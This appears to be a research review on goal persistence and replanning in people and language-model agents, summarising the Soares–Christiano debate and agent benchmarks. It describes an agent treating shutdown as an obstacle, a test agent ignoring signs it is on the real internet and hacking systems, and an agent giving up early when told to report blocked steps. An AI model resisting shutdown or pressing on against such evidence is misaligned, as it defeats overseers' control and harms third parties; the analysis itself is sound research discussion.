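As computers get better at planning, making a new plan may take almost no effort. In Tewari's model, an agent that plans without effort and has a stability price of zero should replan after every disturbance, as long as the goal is still worth pursuing. The only reason to keep an inferior plan would then be that others rely on it. Agents would no longer need intentions to save deliberation, which is one of Bratman's reasons for having them, but would still need them to coordinate.

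However, the model assumes that the agent knows what each option is worth. When it doesn't, replanning can be harmful even if it takes no effort. The grid agent with crossed wires went back and forth between two cells because it replanned after every move. From column 2, its first plan was to go two cells north, five east and two south. Had it followed this plan to the end, it would have gone two south, five east and two north and reached the goal, because the wall has the same shape on both sides. That would have been luck, and in most places a plan based on crossed wires would fail. But an agent that keeps changing direction may never get far enough for any of its plans to work, so it has some reason to persist that doesn't involve other people.

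The travel results are broadly consistent with the threshold. Replanning with the strongest model outperformed hierarchical repair only when there were several disruptions at once, which usually cause deeper damage than a single one. Tewari placed the results on the theoretical model's diagram by judgement, without fitting the model to them. The paper's more than one million numerical checks confirm that its conclusions follow from its assumptions, but they can't show that real repairs take as much effort as the model assumes.

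### Why people hold on to goals

People persist with goals more than a simple comparison of costs and benefits would justify. *The adaptive value of stubborn goals* (Holton, Niv and O'Reilly, 2025) describes an experiment in which adults and children chose between two goals and learned the costs either before or after choosing. Those who chose first tended to stick with their goal after seeing the costs. They had not yet invested anything in it, so the familiar sunk-cost effect, in which people continue because of what they have already spent, does not explain their persistence.

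Holton and colleagues suggest three ways in which such stubbornness could be useful:

- **It saves thought.** Someone who decides in the morning to make lasagne can ignore other recipes all day, and a housemate can pick up the pasta.
- **It protects a decision from temptation.** Cooking may seem the better choice at noon and a takeaway the better one at seven, when the shop is next door and dinner is an hour off.
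- **It provides motivation when the real reward is distant or abstract.** People may play football to stay healthy and see their friends, but during the match they try to score, which is much easier to act on.

In their examples, people are often flexible about how to reach a goal but won't reconsider the goal itself. If the local shop has no lasagne sheets, the cook may drive across town rather than make something else. This is James's "fixed end, varying means", and it can be a mistake when a different dinner would have been just as good.

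People do still monitor their goals. In one experiment, participants worked towards a goal while its value and the values of the alternatives kept changing. They increasingly ignored rises in the value of the alternatives but kept responding when their own goal lost value. Holton and colleagues propose that people compare their current goal with a stored standard, such as the progress they expected to make, rather than repeatedly with the alternatives. Animals seem to use a similar rule when they leave a feeding place that yields less than the average for their surroundings. Like the Tileworld agent with the free signal, someone who follows this rule notices when a goal is failing but may miss a better one.

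The argument shows that persistence can be adaptive, but not that people persist by the right amount. In laboratory tasks, people who stick to their goals usually earn less. Holton and colleagues reply that such tasks leave out temptation, the effort of deliberating and the other people who depend on a decision. This is reasonable, but it would be more convincing if people became more committed when those pressures were stronger, which is still an open question. The evidence that goals suppress temptation is also limited. In one study that Holton and colleagues cite, reminding people of a goal such as studying made them slower to recognise a word for a related temptation, such as "basketball", but slower word recognition is only weak evidence that people would resist the temptation itself.

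Persistence can also come from failing to monitor a goal. In a recent experiment, more apathetic people continued a sequence of actions for too long, apparently because they had trouble changing what they were doing. A meta-analysis found that people who can let go of goals tend to have less stress and better wellbeing. Among people at risk of depression, however, letting go was associated with more depressive symptoms, possibly because depression makes people give up goals they could still have reached.

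## Do language-model agents keep their goals and replan around obstacles?

A language model is a neural network that has learned to continue text, and an agent built on one works in a loop. The model reads a written goal and a record of what has happened so far, then chooses an action, such as running a command or clicking a link. Another program carries out the action and adds the result to the record. Because the model rereads the goal and the record as text before every action, the network itself doesn't have to retain either. The policy in the theorem about world models didn't have to retain them either.

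The agent's goal is therefore easy to find, but people disagree about whether the model wants to reach it or is only good at working out how.

### Does skill at long tasks require wanting something?

In 2023, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares argued that being good at long tasks and wanting things are more or less the same thing. By "wanting" he meant only that a system brings about some outcome from many starting points and despite obstacles, which is close to goal-directedness in the wide sense. He made no claim about what happens inside the system.

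His reason was that unexpected events keep disrupting plans. If each task involves fifty surprises, an agent that returns to its target after 90 per cent of surprises will complete about 0.5 per cent of tasks (0.9^50), while one that returns after 99 per cent will complete about 60 per cent. The agent can't avoid this by planning for every case in advance, because just twenty surprises with two possible outcomes each produce about a million cases.

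Soares also claimed, with less support, that the target an agent keeps returning to may differ from the one its developers trained it on or the one its user asked for. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but they ended up wanting things like good meals and friends, and they invented birth control. An agent with its own target might treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

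Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied that a system can be good at finding actions that lead to X without wanting X. If it does just as well when we ask for Y instead, then whoever writes the prompt controls what it "wants" in Soares's sense. Christiano thought this sense of the word was too weak to support arguments that AI is dangerous, because those arguments depend on people being unable to control or test what an AI wants.

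Other participants in the discussion answered him in two main ways. One answer was that he was looking at the wrong system, because the loop that repeatedly prompts the network for the next step towards X keeps returning to X, even if the network itself has no target. The other was that Soares had never said that getting X requires wanting X, only that it requires wanting something. A system that works hard to answer a question about X may have answering the question as its goal.

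Someone objected to Soares that a chess program plans many moves ahead but does nothing if you turn over the board. So an agent can be persistent about one kind of obstacle and indifferent to others.

Both sides can accept that the whole agent is goal-directed in the wide sense. Their main disagreement is over whether the prompt will still determine the agent's target as agents get better at long tasks. Experiments on how agents recover from obstacles mostly address the prior question of how reliably they return to the target at all.

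### When a tool stops working

In *Hell or High Water* (August 2025), Wang, Hager and colleagues tested whether agents could find a backup plan. They gave agents 830 database questions and a searchable library of 4,450 functions. Every question had at least two solutions that used different functions. For example, one function might list the singers who are older than average, while two others could find the average age and then list the singers above it. The researchers disabled the first suitable function the agent tried and told the agent to try a different one.

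| Model | Correct with no failures | Correct after a function failed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.4% | 41.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 64.1% | 35.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 38.9% |
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 38.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42.3% | 23.3% |

Larger models answered more questions correctly, but their accuracy still fell when a function failed. In 53 to 66 per cent of the unsuccessful runs, the right function never appeared in the agent's search results. When Qwen 2.5 instead received only the three functions needed for a question's two solutions, it lost little accuracy after a failure. The agents' main problem therefore seems to have been finding another way to reach the goal, since they could see the goal throughout.

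Some agents also persisted when they should have stopped. When Wang and colleagues removed every correct function, Qwen 2.5 generally kept trying, while Llama 3.3 often gave up early.

Switching to another tool isn't always right either. *When Tools Fail* (2026) describes a date-conversion tool that returned an error the first time an agent called it. One model called it again and recovered, while another abandoned it and left the rest of the task unfinished. Like the robot at the stuck door, an agent that meets an error has to decide whether the error is a chance failure or a sign of a lasting change.

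### Replanning on live websites

Aghzal, Stein and Yao studied replanning in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (March 2026), using 104 website tasks, such as finding the nearest branch of a shop and saving it as the home store. They mainly tested GPT-5 nano, and compared it with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model wrote a list of subgoals and tried to achieve each one by clicking and typing. Once per task, if it repeatedly failed at a subgoal, it could either continue from the last subgoal it had achieved or write a new plan.

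Replanning substantially increased the share of subgoals and tasks that GPT-5 nano completed, but helped Gemini 2.5 Flash very little. The new plans were less like the ones people had written for the same tasks, with exact matches for 56 per cent of the human steps, down from 61 per cent before replanning. Aghzal and colleagues conclude that exploring the website had led to plans that were easier to carry out. But replanning also gave the agent more attempts, which may explain some of the improvement.

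The agents had bigger problems than planning. Even with a human plan, GPT-5 nano completed only 36 per cent of the tasks. About a third of its actions changed nothing on the page, and it repeated one action more than three times in about a tenth of its failures. These success rates are uncertain because GPT-5 nano also judged whether each task succeeded.

### When an unstated assumption fails

A disabled function announces itself, but many changes don't. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, published in September, tested seven models on computer tasks in which something had changed without the agent being told. They created each changed task as follows:

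1. GPT-5.5 solved the original task.
2. A model looked for assumptions on which the solution relied, such as being able to write files to a certain folder.
3. It changed the environment so that one assumption was false, but left the instructions and the test for success alone.
4. The researchers kept the new task only if the old solution failed, an adapted one worked, and GPT-5.5 solved it at least once.

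These are the success rates on two of the three sets of tasks:

| Model | Endless Terminals, original | Endless Terminals, changed | Terminal-Bench 2, original | Terminal-Bench 2, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 88.8% | 79.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% | 75.9% | 46.6% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 73.8% | 61.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% | 66.0% | 54.0% |
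| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% | 28.0% | 13.3% |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% | 40.0% | 16.6% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% | 21.1% | 6.9% |

Models that did better on the original tasks didn't always adapt better to changes. GPT-5.4-mini did slightly better than Kimi-2.6 on the original Endless Terminals tasks but much worse on the changed ones. The comparison probably favours GPT-5.5, because the researchers kept only tasks that it could solve. They also selected changes that broke a working solution, so the table doesn't show how much an ordinary software update would affect performance.

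When Singh and colleagues told the agents what had changed, but not what to do about it, the agents recovered about 72 per cent of the lost performance on average. Most of the difficulty therefore lay in discovering and understanding the change. But noticing the change was often not enough. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 both recognised that something was different in about 80 per cent of runs. GPT-5.5 identified the cause in 79 per cent and revised its approach in 78 per cent, compared with only 55 and 47 per cent for Grok-4.20. The weaker models more often retried what had just failed.

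Training can improve an agent's ability to adapt when a task changes. An eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained only on ordinary tasks solved 11 per cent of the changed tasks. It solved 29 per cent after training on both original and changed versions of tasks, and 38 per cent when that training also required it to label each action as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. Ordinary training had raised its success much more on unchanged tasks than on changed ones, so adapting to a change seems to be partly a separate skill.

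### Results on newer models

The most recent models handle simple tool failures very well. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, November 2026) had agents read files, create an issue and write a report in GitLab, a platform for managing software projects. It introduced faults such as temporary refusals and lost confirmations. Of 84 runs in which recovery was possible, Claude Opus 5.5 completed all 84 and GPT-6.1 Sol completed 83, with the outcome of the other unknown. GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024, completed 67.

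These tasks were much easier than finding a backup plan among thousands of functions. The prompt supplied the exact text to write, and a control program handled part of the recovery automatically. The results show that current models can finish a short, familiar procedure after an interruption, but the tasks didn't test how they would respond to a change that nobody has described.

Another of Gupta's experiments is relevant to Christiano's reply. When an agent tried to finish too early, it received either a neutral reminder or advice that listed the unfinished steps and ended by telling it to report the task as incomplete if a required step remained blocked. GPT-4o mini succeeded in 142 of 216 runs with the reminder, but only 124 with the advice. In 20 cases, only the agent with the reminder succeeded. The obstacle in all 20 was a rate limit that lasted one or five seconds, and the agent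 with the advice stopped using tools and reported that it couldn't finish.

The instruction to report failure may have caused this, though Gupta notes that another part of the message could be responsible. Either way, a short message was enough to change whether the agent persisted. This fits Christiano's view that people can control such agents through their prompts, but the effect here was unintended, since the advice was meant to help the agent finish. The result is also weak evidence about whether an agent would give up a goal it learned in training.

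Physical tasks remain harder. In *AgentRoboCritic* (2026), also from November, current models including GPT-6 Astra controlled robots directly. They recovered from 39 per cent of the analysed failures within ten actions and from 58 per cent by the end of the attempt. They completed the task in 75 per cent of attempts that had no failures, compared with 40 per cent of those that had one or two. Failures are probably more common on difficult tasks, so they may not account for the whole difference.

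### Losing track of the world

An agent can also fail because its record of the world has become wrong. *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* (Song and Cai, June 2026) tested this in three simulated environments, where agents moved objects between rooms, found their way through locked doors or called tools in the right order. After each step, the agent updated a written description of the world, which Song and Cai compared with the simulator's true state.

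Success fell steeply once the agent had too much to keep track of. In the task with movable objects, Claude Haiku 4.5 always succeeded when the state size was 5 and never when it was 20 or more. Song and Cai chose this environment for their main tests partly because success had dropped suddenly in pilot runs, so the steepness may not be typical of other tasks.

They then examined failed runs near the point of collapse, using Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o mini. They recorded when the agent's description first became mostly wrong over several steps, and when the agent first tried something impossible. The description went wrong first in 71–78 per cent of runs, usually by about two steps. Both happened together in 22–26 per cent, and the impossible action came first in at most 3 per cent.

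This is good evidence that a degraded record often precedes bad actions, but the order alone can't prove that the record causes them. An overloaded model might get worse at both tracking and choosing, with its choices getting worse later. Correcting the record mid-run would be a stronger test. If the agent's actions became valid again, the record was probably the problem.

Re-reading the goal before every step doesn't help an agent whose record is wrong. Shakey's monitoring program had the same weakness when the robot's model was out of date.

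More seriously, an agent might continue a task despite evidence that its picture of the situation is false. For example, an agent in a security test might be told that it is in a simulation when a setup mistake has connected it to the internet. If it discounted the signs that its surroundings were real and kept going, it could break into somebody's system.

An agent could make this mistake even if it weighed the evidence correctly. Suppose its instructions make it 99 per cent sure that it is in a simulation, and it then sees something ten times as likely in the real world as in a simulation. The chance that its surroundings are real rises from 1 per cent to about 9 per cent (0.1/1.09). The agent would still be right to conclude that it is probably in a simulation, but a 9 per cent chance of breaking into somebody's system is a good reason to stop and ask. Task-completion scores don't measure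 this, because persistence counts as a success whether or not the agent should have continued.

### Maps and plans inside a network

In all these experiments, researchers use what an agent does or writes to infer what it keeps. They can also look for goals and plans in the network itself with a probe, a small program that learns to predict a fact, such as where the goal is, from the network's internal activity.

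In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (February 2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues applied probes to GPT-OSS-20B as it moved through grids much like the one with the U-shaped wall. The model received the whole grid as text at each step. The share of optimal moves fell from 97 per cent on the smallest grids (7 by 7 cells) to 79 per cent on the largest (15 by 15).

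The probe identified about 70 per cent of cells correctly as wall, open floor, agent or goal. It usually placed the agent and the goal within about two cells of their true positions, but was much vaguer about walls. A second probe tried to predict the model's next moves:

| | Before the model reasons in writing | After it reasons | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First move correct | 40% | 54% | 25% |
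| First four moves correct | 13% | 9% | 0.4% |

The network's activity contained some information about the next move and later ones. After the network wrote out its reasoning, the next move was easier to decode, but the map and later moves were harder. Perhaps the network no longer needs the wider layout once it has chosen a move.

Depending on the size of the grid, 42–74 per cent of the model's bad moves would have been optimal if the decoded map had been correct. Arghal and colleagues take this as a sign that many of these errors came from an imprecise picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. The figures are weaker evidence than they look, because on an open grid with the goal to the north-east, two of the four moves are optimal, so even a random move would often fit a wrong map. In mazes without loops, where there is usually only one best move, the figure was 37 per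 cent, compared with roughly 25 per cent by chance.

When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned from descriptions of games that keys are worth collecting. If so, this is a small example of training affecting what an agent pursues despite a prompt that gives it a different goal, as Soares's second claim would predict. But the model still reached the goal in 99 per cent of the runs without a door, so the prompt had far more influence.

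The goal was visible in the text at every step, so this experiment doesn't show that the network holds on to its goal. It also doesn't show that the network uses the decoded information, and Arghal and colleagues say they have not yet established a causal link.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does provide causal evidence, but for a different kind of network. It studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make the puzzle impossible. The agent was trained with a model-free method and had no explicit world model. Using probes, the researchers still found concepts in its network that are useful for planning, and the agent used these concepts to build plans step by step as it played. The researchers could steer the agent's behaviour by altering these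 internal plans.

So we can't tell what a trained agent stores from the name of its training method. Model-free training can produce a network that plans, even though a strictly model-free learner does not plan. The Sokoban agent also used its internal plans to choose its actions, which goes beyond what the theorem about world models proved.

### Can anyone measure whether an agent has a goal?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no behavioural test or probe can measure goal-directedness objectively. Under one definition they discuss, an agent is goal-directed to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by assuming it pursues a given goal as well as possible. Their usual example is a mouse looking for cheese in a maze.

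If there is no cheese in the maze, every path is equally good, so a mouse's determined search looks the same as random wandering. Even when there is cheese, it isn't clear how to describe the goal. The mouse might want this piece, any cheese, something yellow, or just to stop being hungry. If two mice respond to each other, working out what either is trying to do quickly becomes too complicated to compute.

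Rajcic and Søgaard raise two objections to probes. First, different networks, or even different parts of one network, could pursue the same goal in different ways, so a probe that works on one may fail on another. Second, part of a goal may lie outside the agent. For example, a mouse that looks for something yellow may reliably find cheese without representing cheese. They also cite recordings from mice whose brain cells tracked progress through a task, and conclude that a mouse need not explicitly represent a goal to reach it.

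To test whether goals can be found inside a network, researchers trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained probes to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The probes did no better than chance. But this is weak evidence against probes like those used on GPT-OSS-20B, which read a single network's activity while it was working. The small networks had all learned their tasks, so the difference must have been in their weights in some form, and running them on examples from both tasks would probably have revealed it.

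How to describe the goal is a more serious problem. There may be no fact about whether the mouse wants "cheese" or "this cheese" until we say what difference that would make. Once we have, an experiment can often decide between the two. For example, we can swap the piece for another and see whether the mouse still goes to it. Removing the door did the same for GPT-OSS-20B, separating an interest in reaching the goal from an interest in keys. The experimenter chooses which descriptions to compare, but the result still depends on the agent.

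Rajcic and Søgaard think such measurements show how well a particular description fits an agent, and they recommend watching how behaviour develops in realistic simulations. Researchers could test Christiano's question in the same way, without settling what a goal is. They could train agents on long tasks with one target, put a different target in the prompt, and see which one the agents return to after a surprise.
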